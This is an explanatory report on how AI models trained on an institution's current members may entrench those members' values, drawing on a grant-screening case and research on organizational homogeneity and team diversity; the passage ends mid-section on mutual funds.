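# Entrenchment risks when AI learns values from an institution's current members

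## What it means to train an AI on an institution's members

An institution can train an AI system on its members' past decisions. A model trained on a bank's loan decisions or a university's admissions files, for example, can sort new cases, recommend decisions or make them. Most of what it learns comes from incumbents, the institution's current members, rather than from former members, rejected applicants, future members or outsiders the institution affects. Incumbents applied for their jobs, got them and stayed, so their views may differ from those of the other groups. The risk is that the model reproduces incumbents' values and then helps choose and shape their successors, which could make those values hard to change.

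### A foundation and its model

Suppose a grant-making foundation has 40 staff. When an established research team and a newcomer submit proposals of similar quality, 28 of the staff tend to favor the established team and 12 the newcomer. The foundation trains a model on the staff's past decisions and ratings, hoping to reduce the amount they have to read.

The foundation's files contain less than its staff know. They record scores, acceptances and rejections, but mostly lack the reasons, the arguments that the 12 lost in meetings, and any trace of the newcomers who heard that the foundation rarely funds people like them and never applied. From these files the model learns which features of a proposal go with a high score, perhaps a long publication list or the phrasing of earlier winners. It can therefore come to favor established teams without being instructed to.

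Once in use, the model sets aside the proposals with the lowest predicted scores and attaches a recommendation to the rest. Program officers with sixty proposals to read follow its recommendation in close cases. An officer who overrules it has to write a justification, and after a year of this, two of the 12 leave. The foundation also asks job candidates to rate some old proposals and compares their ratings with the model's, which makes a candidate who leans towards newcomers look like a poor judge. Suppose that after three years the split has moved from 28 and 12 to 33 and 7.

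Then the foundation retrains the model on the new decisions. Fewer of these come from people who favor newcomers, the staff saw the model's recommendations when making them, and the newcomers whom the model set aside appear only as more rejections. This is a feedback loop in which the model learns from people, influences them, and then learns from them again. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not break the loop because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out, the influence reaches people before anyone records their behavior as "human" data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding mistake developers make when they treat people's preferences as independent evidence, even though the model has already helped to form them.

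The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, has built part of this loop. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation screens applications. Three language models learn from the full texts of earlier proposals and the scores that expert reviewers gave them. If all three place a new proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees review it, and it is kept in the competition if either has a reasonable doubt about excluding it. In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals and the reviewers reinstated 35. In the 2025 round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the models flagged 122 of 714 and the reviewers reinstated 46.

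The foundation retrains these models every year. As the system matures, the foundation plans to include proposals discarded at the AI step, which never received a peer-review score, among its examples of proposals "unlikely to succeed." Human experts will curate the data. At a workshop, reviewers in the pilot worried that an algorithm learning from "a limited number of people repeated every year" would pick up that group's biases. The foundation proposed rotating the reviewers or drawing them from a larger pool. This case is still milder than the invented one because the scores come from some 200 remote reviewers rather than permanent staff, and the screening models do not choose those reviewers, although the foundation uses separate AI methods to help with that.

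It is hard to say how many funders do anything similar. Researchers from Stanford University and Project Evident found that nearly half of funders use some kind of AI, but according to Future of Good's *Foundation launches AI tool to speed up funders’ financial due diligence*, it is unclear how many use general chatbots and how many use custom tools that learn from internal data.

### Learning from decisions and learning from judgments

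Writing the foundation's values down as rules instead tends to fail, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason why. It defines values as systematic preferences, which show in what a person consistently chooses, and argues that most are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it. Many of the 28 would sincerely deny that they favor established teams, so their choices are better evidence of their values than their statements. Two families of training methods use choices as evidence in this way.

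Learning from demonstrations means training a system on recorded human decisions, either to copy them or to infer the goals behind them. To train a system to copy, the foundation has a model predict the decision on each old proposal and adjusts the model to reduce its errors. A system that infers goals looks for the aims that best explain the decisions, then pursues those aims in new cases, where it may choose differently from any officer. Demonstrations take little extra effort to collect because members produce them in the course of ordinary work. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta sent its US staff a memo saying that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with some screenshots, to train AI agents, and that they could help just by doing their daily work. This example illustrates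 the method more than the risk, because navigating a dropdown menu reveals little about anyone's values. But Meta was also preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce, and anything it records after such a cut comes from the people who remain.

Preference learning means training a system on people's judgments of which of two outputs or actions is better. The foundation might show an officer two proposals, or two draft assessments of one proposal, and ask which is better. After many such comparisons, the system can estimate which options people tend to pick, and further training makes it more likely to produce or recommend them. This method can cover cases that never came up in the files, such as a newcomer with a strange but careful plan. It also raises a question that copying leaves hidden. If all 40 staff compare the same two proposals and split 28 to 12, what should the system learn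 from the 12?

### Values and factual beliefs

The 28 and the 12 disagree partly about facts. One officer may believe that newcomers abandon their projects more often, which completion rates can show to be wrong. Another may accept that newcomers are a little riskier and still think that a foundation ought to give them a chance. That is a value. People can argue against it, and those it harms can protest, but no data can disprove it. Qiu and colleagues draw a similar line between domains where objective truth is possible, in which a population may settle on a false belief such as geocentrism, and domains without it, in which the danger is a harmful belief such as support for slavery.

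Nobody can tell from a rejection in the files which of the two led to it, and a model trained to copy rejections learns both. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) examines an alternative, which is to train the algorithm only to estimate probabilities and apply the decision-maker's preferences afterwards. At the foundation, a model would predict whether a project will finish, and the staff would decide openly how much risk a newcomer's project may carry. According to the paper, this order can lead to better decisions even when judged by those same preferences. It also lets people see the preferences and change them without retraining the model.

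The check on factual beliefs is weaker than it looks, though, because a funder sees results only from projects that somebody funds. If the foundation stops funding newcomers, it stops learning how well they do. *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, reports that la Caixa's system counts each rejection that two experts confirm as a "win" that needs no further human input. During the pilot, the foundation could detect mistaken rejections because it ran the models alongside ordinary peer review and compared the outcomes. One of the 86 proposals that the models and reviewers would have rejected went on to win a grant. That is a low error rate for rejections, but the foundation funds only 25 to 33 projects in a round, and the proposal it would have lost was unusual. In live use, nobody sends the rejected proposals to peer review, so the foundation would not see an error of this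 kind.

Funders often test a model against their own staff. The social-innovation funder MIT Solve audited 80 applications that its screening tool had passed or failed, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that human reviewers agreed with the tool on 70. Such an audit is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it cannot catch a bias that the staff and the tool share.

### Homogenization, entrenchment and lock-in

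Homogenization means that members, or their decisions, become more alike over time. Entrenchment means that an institution's values become harder to change, whether or not its members have become more alike. Value lock-in is entrenchment so strong that the values persist indefinitely, even when there are good reasons to change them.

Opinions at the foundation could converge while its policy stays as easy to change as before. Suppose eight of the 12 retire and their replacements all favor established teams, making the split 36 to 4. The board still sets policy by a simple vote. In the spring it reserves a fifth of the budget for newcomers, the technical team adjusts the model within a week, and the staff carry out the new policy without much fuss.

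Entrenchment can also happen while the staff remain divided, even if a majority, 22 of the 40, comes to favor newcomers. Over the years the foundation lets its outside readers go, plans its budget around automated screening and loses the ability to run a full review. The new majority may then want to fund more newcomers and find that the foundation lacks the people and the data to do so. The la Caixa case hints at this problem. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues note that the evaluation criteria have to stay stable through the life of the program, because otherwise the models learn from obsolete ones. So when a funder changes its mind about what good research is, its existing training data become less useful.

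Lock-in is the extreme form of entrenchment, but it requires neither homogenization nor a slow build-up. A founder could sign a deed under which a frozen copy of today's model awards every grant forever and nobody has the power to change it. All 40 staff could still disagree with one another and with the model. In practice, a single foundation will rarely reach lock-in because, for example, a court might amend the deed or the money might run out.

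In an interview with DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr describes a society's entrenched features as the foundational ones that are hardest to change. Entrenched features can still change. A review of Starr's book in Democracy Journal notes that slave owners entrenched their power in many ways but eventually had to give it up. Entrenchment can also protect things worth keeping. For example, making Social Security universal made it harder to repeal. If the foundation had entrenched a commitment to judge proposals without looking at the applicant's name, few people would consider that a danger.

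Writers disagree about what counts as lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) objects to defining it as a state that nobody can leave, because this omits rulers who could change course but never will. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, who define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. It concedes that this definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of early choices. Qiu and colleagues include shrinking diversity in their concept of lock-in and use loss of diversity to measure it. The fall in diversity they measure directly shows homogenization, but showing lock-in also requires evidence that people cannot or will not reverse the fall.

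### Where the chain could break

The worry about entrenchment depends on four linked claims: current members are a narrow sample, training narrows it further, the system then influences people, and the result is hard to change. Evidence for one claim barely supports the others.

An institution's current members may not be alike in the ways that matter. Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory predicts that members of an organization grow more alike, but a foundation that recruits widely could have staff as varied as its applicants. Before its pilot, la Caixa checked whether its reviewers had introduced systematic biases, for example by gender or geography, and found none. In the pilot, however, besides the flagged proposal that later won a grant, the reviewers turned down another future winner that the algorithm had not flagged. Both projects looked very different from what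 normally succeeds in the program, so the reviewers as well as the models favored familiar kinds of work.

Whether training narrows the sample depends on the method. If the foundation's model always recommends what most of the staff would choose, it recommends the established team in every close contest. The view of the 30% who prefer the newcomer then disappears from its advice, even though they are still on the staff. A model that reproduced the proportions would recommend the newcomer about three times in ten.

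The influence on people is better documented. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals, some with AI recommendations and some without. Across 3,002 decisions, those with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. An earlier version of the study, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, found evaluators 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI advice. But both groups with AI screened better than the group without it, so some of their deference was justified. Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, adds that deeper engagement with the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal led evaluators to override it more often. The advice came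 from GPT-4, an older general-purpose model, so the study measures how advice affects evaluators on one occasion. It does not test what happens when a model learns from evaluators it has influenced. Lane and colleagues do report signs that written explanations may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential, and errors of that kind would feed the foundation's loop.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno take the loop seriously, but they call the evidence that people hand over their judgment "uneven" and deny that homogenization is inevitable. They say it depends on measurable factors, such as how similar the available models are and how closely people follow their advice. They also warn that a person who formally has the last word can end up approving whatever the machine recommends when there is too little time or information to contest it. La Caixa's reviewers do not fit that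 description, since they rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in both 2023 and 2025.

Resistance to change has the thinnest support of the four. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should serve, argues that values and institutions make each other hard to change, and that AI aligned to people's existing preferences adds to this by articulating those preferences fluently and supplying justifications for them. As evidence that values can outlast the conditions that produced them, it cites research on Italian cities, where civic habits still reflect whether a city governed itself in the Middle Ages. But this argument is about whole countries, and the Italian habits persisted for centuries without AI. The 40-person foundation can replace its director or delete its model. No experiment limited to one screening round can show whether it would still do so after ten years of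 the model's advice, with a staff hired partly for agreeing with the model.

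## How organizations come to hold similar people

In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations filter their members. His attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) theory explains how a workplace can grow more uniform even if nobody in it changes their mind.

### Three filters, and a process that changes people

People apply to employers that seem to suit them, so an organization's applicants already differ from the wider pool of people who could do the job (attraction). The organization then hires the applicants who have the attributes it wants (selection), and those who turn out to fit badly leave sooner than the rest (attrition). The people who remain shape the organization's reputation and sit on its hiring panels, so they influence who applies and who is hired next.

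These steps can make an organization's members more alike even if each step is mild. Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified to work at the grant-making foundation. Half favor established research teams and half favor newcomers. Of those who favor established teams, 100 apply, the foundation hires 20, and 15 are still there five years later. Of those who favor newcomers, 70 apply, the foundation hires 10, and 5 are still there. The share who favor established teams rises from 50% of the qualified people to 59% of the applicants, 67% of the hires and 75% of those who stayed.

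According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a study of European managers, Schneider meant the theory to cover values, attitudes and needs as well as personality, but researchers have mostly tested it on personality. He thought similarity within an organization was undesirable because it might hinder innovation. He also expected founders and leaders to strongly influence who ends up in an organization. In line with this, a 2005 study by Giberson, Resick and Dickson found that employees' personalities tended to fit their chief executive's.

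Socialization, by contrast, changes the people who stay. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) describes two ways work can do this. A job can strengthen the traits that led someone to it, so a sociable person who goes into sales may become more sociable. Or it can reward behavior that does not come naturally, until repetition makes it a habit. James March's model of organizational learning starts from the similar idea that members absorb the beliefs of the organization they join.

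Replacement and socialization can produce the same staff survey results but have different consequences. If a foundation officer who favors newcomers quits, she still holds her view, the foundation could still ask her for it, and her old ratings stay in the files. If she stays and adopts the majority view, or merely stops arguing, her new ratings look like sincere support for established teams. When a model is trained on those ratings, the data don't show whether she changed her mind or gave up.

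### Similarity at one moment

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, ran the first comprehensive test of the theory. They compared about 13,000 managers from 142 US organizations at a single point in time, using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that scores people on four dimensions, such as introversion against extraversion. According to the European study, the organization a manager worked for accounted for 24% of the variance in these managers' scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. That is a substantial effect for a single fact about someone, but about three quarters of the variance still came from differences among colleagues and noise in the questionnaire, so managers at the same company were still a varied group.

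The European study repeated this test on 2,745 managers in 165 organizations across 30 countries. It also measured how closely colleagues resembled each other, which the American study had not done. Two firms can have different average personalities even if the people in each vary widely. Managers' personalities did differ between the European organizations, but agreement between their profiles was only 10% to 39% within organizations, compared with 30% to 63% within industry sectors and 56% to 68% within countries. People rarely choose a country the way they choose an employer, so the high agreement within countries probably comes from something other than ASA, such as upbringing.

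The study concludes that organizations may be less homogeneous than earlier work suggested, and that the warnings about ASA were unnecessary. The figures support the first conclusion for personality, but they provide little evidence about values, because a personality questionnaire does not measure what managers think their organization ought to do.

Some of the similarity inside an organization also comes from the kinds of jobs it fills. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues (2009), in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, compared the personalities of 6,582 people from eight organizations and eight occupations. People resembled others in their organization, but they resembled others in their occupation more. An accountant at a bank may have more in common with accountants elsewhere than with the bank's other staff. If the bank trains a model only on its accountants'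 decisions, the model may pick up the bank's habits and also the profession's, which hiring accountants from other firms would do little to correct.

All of these studies measure staff at a single point in time, so they cannot show a trend. If 70% of one foundation's staff had always favored established teams, and 30% of another's had, a survey in any year would find a large difference between the two even though neither had become more uniform. Testing for homogenization requires measurements from at least two points in time. Rossetti and colleagues add that a snapshot of current staff makes it hard to tell whether those people were alike when they arrived, became alike at work, or are the ones who remained after others left.

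### Following people over time

*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018) measured personality in several waves and samples, and estimated how much each step in Schneider's theory contributed. Organizations became more homogeneous internally and more different from one another, though to varying degrees. Selection contributed most to the growing similarity within organizations, and attraction to the differences between them. Convergence within organizations was strongest for extraversion.

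The result about selection matters for AI because selection is the step an employer controls most directly and can most easily hand to a model. An employer has little control over who finds it appealing, but it decides how to score applicants.

Rossetti and colleagues used a large German panel survey that followed people's careers from 2005 to 2017. To separate the processes, they tested different groups of people who joined an occupation, left it or stayed in it. They measured the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People with more similar personalities joined more similar occupations. Those whose personalities differed more from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. People who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike, which is consistent with socialization. All three results held in each of three four-year periods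 and over the full twelve years. This is good evidence that the processes exist side by side, but it concerns occupations, while Schneider's theory concerns organizations. The study counts a nurse who moves from one hospital to another as having stayed, even though she has left an organization.

The clearest negative result comes from a single employer. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* (Bretz and Dreher, 1990) examined 529 managers, professionals and technical staff that a multinational oil company hired between 1964 and 1966. The company tested all of them on ten personality traits soon after they arrived, and 174 were still there fifteen years later. If misfits had left, the people who stayed should have differed from the leavers on average, or varied less among themselves. Bretz and Dreher found neither pattern on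 any trait.

They argue that their sample was large enough to detect virtually any effect, with a 90% chance of finding one that explained just 1% of the variance. That overstates the study's power, because the calculation assumes an average group of 356 people, a figure they got by averaging overlapping groups such as "everyone hired" and "everyone who stayed at least three years." The four separate groups they compared average 132 people, which lowers the chance to slightly under half. The study would still have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained 2% of the variance, so it does rule out a large effect of attrition on these traits at this company.

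It does not rule out the rest of the theory. Everyone in the sample had already chosen the company and passed its selection, and *Do birds of a feather* found that selection contributed most to similarity. Other evidence on attrition is mixed too. The European study cites Denton (1999), who found that groups of women with longer average tenure varied more in extraversion, the opposite of what the theory predicts. For personality, then, the case that organizations hire similar people is stronger than the case that they drive out different ones. Bretz and Dreher suggested that researchers look at attitudes, values and interests instead.

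### From personality to party

When an institution trains a model on its members' judgments, their values also matter most. A foundation's staff may all be extraverts and still differ in their funding decisions as much as anyone else, but if they all think that newcomers deserve less money, their decisions will reflect that view.

Political affiliation is a rough stand-in for values, but records of it exist for many people over many years. It seems to affect who makes up an organization from the start. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (2025) finds that people with similar political views prefer to start companies together, even after accounting for age, gender, location and industry.

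The most detailed evidence on established organizations comes from *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, a working paper by Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022). They matched the top earners at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US firms, to voter registration records. A typical team had five or six executives, about three of whom they could identify as Democrats or Republicans. In the March 2025 revision, which covers 2008 to 2022, two executives from the same party were on average 22% more likely to work at the same firm than pairs of executives overall. This tendency was stable until 2016 and roughly doubled by 2022. It also grew within states, metropolitan areas and industries, so Democrats moving to technology firms or to California cannot explain it.

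In an early version of the paper, from 2022 and with data up to 2020, Fos and colleagues reported that executive teams had become more uniform. They described the teams as increasingly partisan, partly because the share of Republicans was growing.

Two more years of data changed the findings. Republicans made up 70% of partisan executives in 2008, 73% in 2016 and 66% in 2022. As the pool of executives moves closer to an even split, randomly drawn teams become more mixed. Two executives picked at random share a party 58% of the time when the pool is 70% Republican (0.7² + 0.3²), and 55% of the time when it is 66% Republican. The abstract that Fos and colleagues were circulating by March 2026 reports that segregation between firms offset 74% of the fall in team homogeneity expected from the changing party mix.

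The average team became slightly more mixed by party, but much less than it would have if executives had not sorted themselves. However, firms became less representative of the pool they recruit from. This change matters more for a company that trains a model on its own executives, because it widens the gap between the people the model learns from and the people the company could have hired.

### Who leaves, and what investors make of it

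In the years when a team became more homogeneous, departures and arrivals accounted for 91% of the increase, according to the March 2025 revision. Executives who switched parties accounted for about 4.5%, and those who registered or voted in a primary for the first time accounted for about 4%.

Fos and colleagues then compared executives within the same firm and year. Those whose party differed from the team's majority were 2.6 percentage points more likely to leave, against an average departure rate of 10.9%. The study counted executives as leaving when they dropped out of the firm's list of top earners, and 85 of the 100 such cases it checked were people who had left the firm altogether. The gap was small and statistically insignificant before 2016, and more than four times as large afterwards. It was also larger in teams with a more lopsided majority, which suggests that the last few dissenters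 in a team are the most likely to leave.

Newcomers tended to share the party of the existing majority. The records do not show who else was available for the job, which weakens this as evidence of biased hiring. Fos and colleagues account for differences between industries and years, but a firm with many Republicans on its team may still attract more Republican candidates, which would produce the same team through attraction rather than selection. Fos and colleagues also cite research in Brazil by Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, which found that business owners are more likely to hire people who share their party.

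The executives seem to have disagreed about facts as well as values. In the month of the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, executives whose party had won were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to sell shares in their own company than colleagues whose party had lost, compared with an average monthly chance of selling of 12%. Colleagues at the same firm were apparently drawing opposite conclusions about its prospects. There was no such gap in 2008 or 2012. Politically misaligned executives were also more likely to leave firms where this disagreement showed, although few cases support this result. A team that loses its political minority in this way also loses forecasts that could have turned out to be right.

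The 2022 abstract also highlighted the finding that a company's share price fell when it announced the departure of a politically misaligned executive. The March 2025 revision keeps this result but moves it to a footnote. Shares fell by 1.75% more for misaligned executives than for aligned ones over the day of the announcement and the next trading day. The abstract in circulation by March 2026 does not mention share prices. The demotion seems right to me on the evidence, since Fos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether investors regretted losing political variety or thought the misaligned executives were better managers. A two-day change in share price is also a poor measure of how a more uniform team performs.

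### Changing minds or changing people

Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization?*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about how teams come to agree. Hudson studied 823 US firms between 2000 and 2022, inferring executives' politics from their campaign donations. Teams under strongly partisan chief executives became more alike and more partisan. To find out why, Hudson tested hiring and influence separately.

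The hiring test used 235,591 appointments to check whether more partisan chief executives were more likely to appoint people from their own side. They were not, with an estimated effect of 0.000. Hudson tested influence by following the same executives through their first five years under a chief executive and checking whether their donations moved towards that person's party. There was no detectable shift in the first four years. In the fifth, executives were 2.3 percentage points more likely to give to the chief executive's party than they had been at the start.

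The hiring result is narrow because it compares strongly partisan chief executives with moderate ones. If all of them favored their own side equally, the test would still find no effect. It also leaves out departures, where Fos and colleagues find a clear gap. Hudson compares executives with their chief executive, whereas Fos and colleagues compare them with the majority of their team.

The evidence for influence is modest too. Only one of the five yearly estimates is statistically significant, and it covers only people who stayed five years, who may have been the most willing to adapt. Donations can also change when beliefs do not. Fos and colleagues prefer voter registration partly for this reason, since 39% of the executives in their sample gave to both parties and employers' business interests can affect donations. Hudson replies that people who wanted to please a new boss would do so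 early, not after several years, but accepts that the data measure what executives express rather than what they believe. Registration can miss real changes in belief, because people can drift far from a party before they change their registration. Studies that rely on it will therefore tend to overstate the role of turnover.

*The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025) also uses donations. Among 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 US companies, the average position moved from modestly conservative to roughly centrist. About 86% of that shift came from people being replaced rather than from individuals changing their positions. This finding and Hudson's can both be true, because executives who move left under one chief executive and right under another cancel out in a national average.

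Steel's result also shows why homogenization and entrenchment need separate evidence. Turnover can make a team more uniform, but here it changed the politics of a whole class of leaders within two decades, as a different mix of people rose through the ranks. About a third of the change came from shifts in which firms were among the 4,000 largest, rather than from change inside existing companies. An institution that never faces this kind of competition, such as a government agency or an endowed foundation, has to rely more on its own recruits for such change.

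### How fast turnover can narrow a staff

A simple calculation shows how much a difference in departure rates can do. Suppose that 5% of the majority and 10% of the minority leave each year, that the organization fills every vacancy, and that nobody changes their mind. Let *m* be the majority's share of the staff and *s* its share of the replacements. Each year the majority loses 0.05*m* of the staff and the minority loses 0.10(1 − *m*), which makes 0.10 − 0.05*m* vacancies in all. The majority's share stops changing when its gains equal its losses:

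*s*(0.10 − 0.05*m*) = 0.05*m*, so *m* = 2*s*/(1 + *s*).

If minority members leave at twice the rate of majority members and 70% of replacements come from the majority, the majority's share settles at 82%. A staff that starts at 70% majority gets halfway there, to 76%, in about eight years. Even if the organization recruits equally from both groups, the majority ends up with 67%. To keep the majority at 70%, the organization would have to draw 46% of its recruits from a minority that makes up 30% of its staff.

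All of this assumes that *s* stays fixed, as it might if the organization recruits from a stable outside pool. Suppose instead that replacements mirror the current staff, so that a staff with 70% in the majority hires 70% majority types. This removes the point at which the drift would stop, though it may look neutral. The majority's share now grows by 0.05*m*(1 − *m*) each year and heads towards 100%. It takes about 27 years to go from 70% to 90%, and another 48 or so to reach 99%.

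| Who replaces the leavers | Where the majority's share ends up | Time from 70% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 54% majority types | 70% | Never |
| 70% majority types | 82% | Never |
| The same mix as current staff | Towards 100% | About 27 years |
| Only majority types | Towards 100% | About 10 years |

The gap in departure rates that Fos and colleagues measured is smaller than the one in this example. Their figures imply that roughly 10.7% of aligned executives and 13.3% of misaligned ones leave each year. If 70% of replacements were majority types, the majority's share would settle at 74%. If replacements mirrored the team, that share would take about 52 years to rise from 70% to 90%. At the average rates for 2008 to 2022, departures alone make a team more uniform slowly, and a change in the supply of recruits could easily outweigh their effect. Departures would make a team uniform faster at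 the larger gap seen since 2016.

Socialization adds to the drift. If 1% of the minority adopted the majority's view each year, the majority's share in the original example would settle at 84% instead of 82%. In a small organization, chance matters more than either effect. At the example's rates, between two and three people would leave a staff of 40 each year, and one unusual hire would move the split by 2.5 points.

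A model trained on incumbents could make the most difference in hiring. If the foundation scores candidates by how well their ratings match those of its current staff, it moves from drawing on a fixed supply of recruits towards selecting people who resemble its staff. If the model always sides with the majority and the foundation hires only people who agree with it, every recruit will share the majority's view. Even then, at these departure rates, the number of staff who support established teams would rise only from 28 to about 31 in three years. For it to reach 33 in that time, as in the invented case, people who favor newcomers would also have to leave faster or change their minds.

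## What similarity costs an organization, and what it gains

Hiring only people who agree with the current staff would narrow the foundation's range of views but would not necessarily make its decisions worse. People who differ can correct one another because they tend to know different things and make different mistakes, but similar people tend to understand and trust one another sooner, so they lose less time to misunderstandings and quarrels.

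### Why shared errors are costly

Suppose ten officers each estimate the percentage of its milestones that a project will reach, and the foundation learns the true figure when the project ends. Each officer is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is typically off by only about 3 points. But if all ten overrate applicants with long publication lists, they will often be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their estimates won't remove the error they share.

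Let *n* be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error, and *c* the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the group's average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*. For *m* judges with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

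*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

The average of ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is only as accurate as the average of 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. It is typically off by 7.4 points, which is not much better than a single judge, who is typically off by 10.

| Correlation between errors | Ten judges are worth | Forty judges are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
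|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 30 more people of the same kind barely improves their combined estimate. A model trained on thousands of these officers' estimates has the same limit, because all the estimates contain the shared error. A group of AI models with similar training also has this weakness.

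Suppose the foundation replaces some of the ten with outsiders whose errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but not with those of the original staff. If each person's error variance, σ², is 100, the variance of the panel's error starts at 55. The first outsider reduces it by 9, the second by 7, and the next three by 5, 3 and 1. So replacing a panel's only outsider with someone like the original staff reduces accuracy far more than going from five outsiders to four.

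The first outsider helps even if she is a poor judge. If her errors are typically 14 points, she is the least accurate person on the panel, yet adding her still reduces the panel's typical error from 7.4 to 6.9 points. A hiring test that scored candidates individually would probably reject her, and a test that compared her ratings with the current staff's might too.

The calculation applies only to factual questions, not to how much risk a newcomer's project *ought* to carry. It also assumes that the foundation collects ten separate judgments and averages them, whereas in a real meeting the outsider might keep quiet or the others might ignore her.

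### Why similar people find it easier to work together

According to social identity theory, people favor those who share their group identity, so a varied team may split into camps that communicate badly or quarrel. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, discuss a 2004 model that covers both this problem and the benefits of varied information. In the model, tension between camps stops people from sharing and working through what they know, so a team can fail to benefit from useful knowledge its members already have.

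There is good evidence that differences cause friction. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, which pooled 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture. Teams with larger differences had somewhat more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and somewhat worse teamwork (−0.13), but performed about as well (−0.01). These teams may have gained about as much from varied information as they lost to friction, or friction may matter less than people expect.

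Some differences do seem to hurt team performance. A 2006 meta-analysis by Peeters and colleagues found that teams performed worse when their members varied more in conscientiousness (−0.24), perhaps because careful people end up redoing careless colleagues' work. Friction can also help, because people who cannot rely on shared assumptions have to state their own, which lets others examine them.

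### What 615 reports add up to

Wallrich and colleagues carried out the most comprehensive meta-analysis of team diversity and performance. They registered their methods before they had results, searched in 13 major languages, and collected 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports. They classed differences between team members as demographic (such as age and gender), job-related (such as function and time in the job) or cognitive (such as education, personality and values).

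The average correlation with performance was positive but tiny in all three groups: 0.014 for demographic differences, 0.020 for cognitive ones and 0.042 for job-related ones. The overall average was 0.024. If variety and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.024 means that a team with more variety than the median has about a 51% chance of performing better than the median. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1, which explains less than 1% of the variance in performance, would be too small to matter. All three group averages were clearly below 0.1.

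The average conceals large differences between settings. By their estimate, the true correlation lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80% of cases, which corresponds to a chance of between 45% and 57% of beating the median. So variety helps some teams noticeably and harms others, but the analysis explains only a little of the difference:

- The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, against 0.020 for other teams.
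- It was 0.056 for outcomes that involve creativity or innovation, against 0.020 for other outcomes.
- Job-related and cognitive variety had a more positive link with performance in complex tasks than in simple ones, but demographic variety did not.
- The link was also more positive in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power.

Whether a team welcomes disagreement may matter more than any of these, but too few studies reported it for Wallrich and colleagues to test.

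This evidence doesn't support a confident claim that homogeneity generally harms performance, or that it helps. A foundation that evaluates research has more reason than most organizations to expect some benefit from variety, because its work is complex, but the expected benefit is still small.

The objection that most of these studies measured the wrong kind of variety has some merit. Of the effect sizes labeled cognitive, 60% concerned people's level of education or the subject of their degree, which are poor guides to what they think a foundation should fund. But in the studies that measured values, the average correlation was not significantly different from zero and was again clearly below 0.1.

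A stronger objection is that almost all of this research assumes a linear relationship, in which each increase in variety has the same effect. The calculation with outsiders suggests a curve, in which going from no dissenters to one has the largest effect. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for a curve. Most of the 33 found support for the curve they predicted, usually one where performance peaks at a moderate level of variety, but only one tested properly for a turning point.

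Published claims also make the effects look larger than they are. Studies designed to test the link between variety and performance reported stronger correlations than studies that recorded variety only as a background variable. Only about a third of the expected significant negative results for demographic variety appeared in print, so even the average of 0.014 may be slightly too high.

### Funds and encyclopedias with mixed politics

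Political views are closer than age or education to the values at issue here, but *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* notes that research on entrepreneurial teams has largely overlooked them. Mutual funds are a good place to study their effect because the market sets a fund's returns and one manager often works on several teams at once. Evans, Prado and colleagues (2020) examined 5,305 team-managed US funds between 1992 and 2016 in *Identity, Diversity, and Team Performance*. They scored managers from −1 to 1 by the balance of their donations to Democrats and Republicans, then measured how far each manager's score was from those of the rest of the team.

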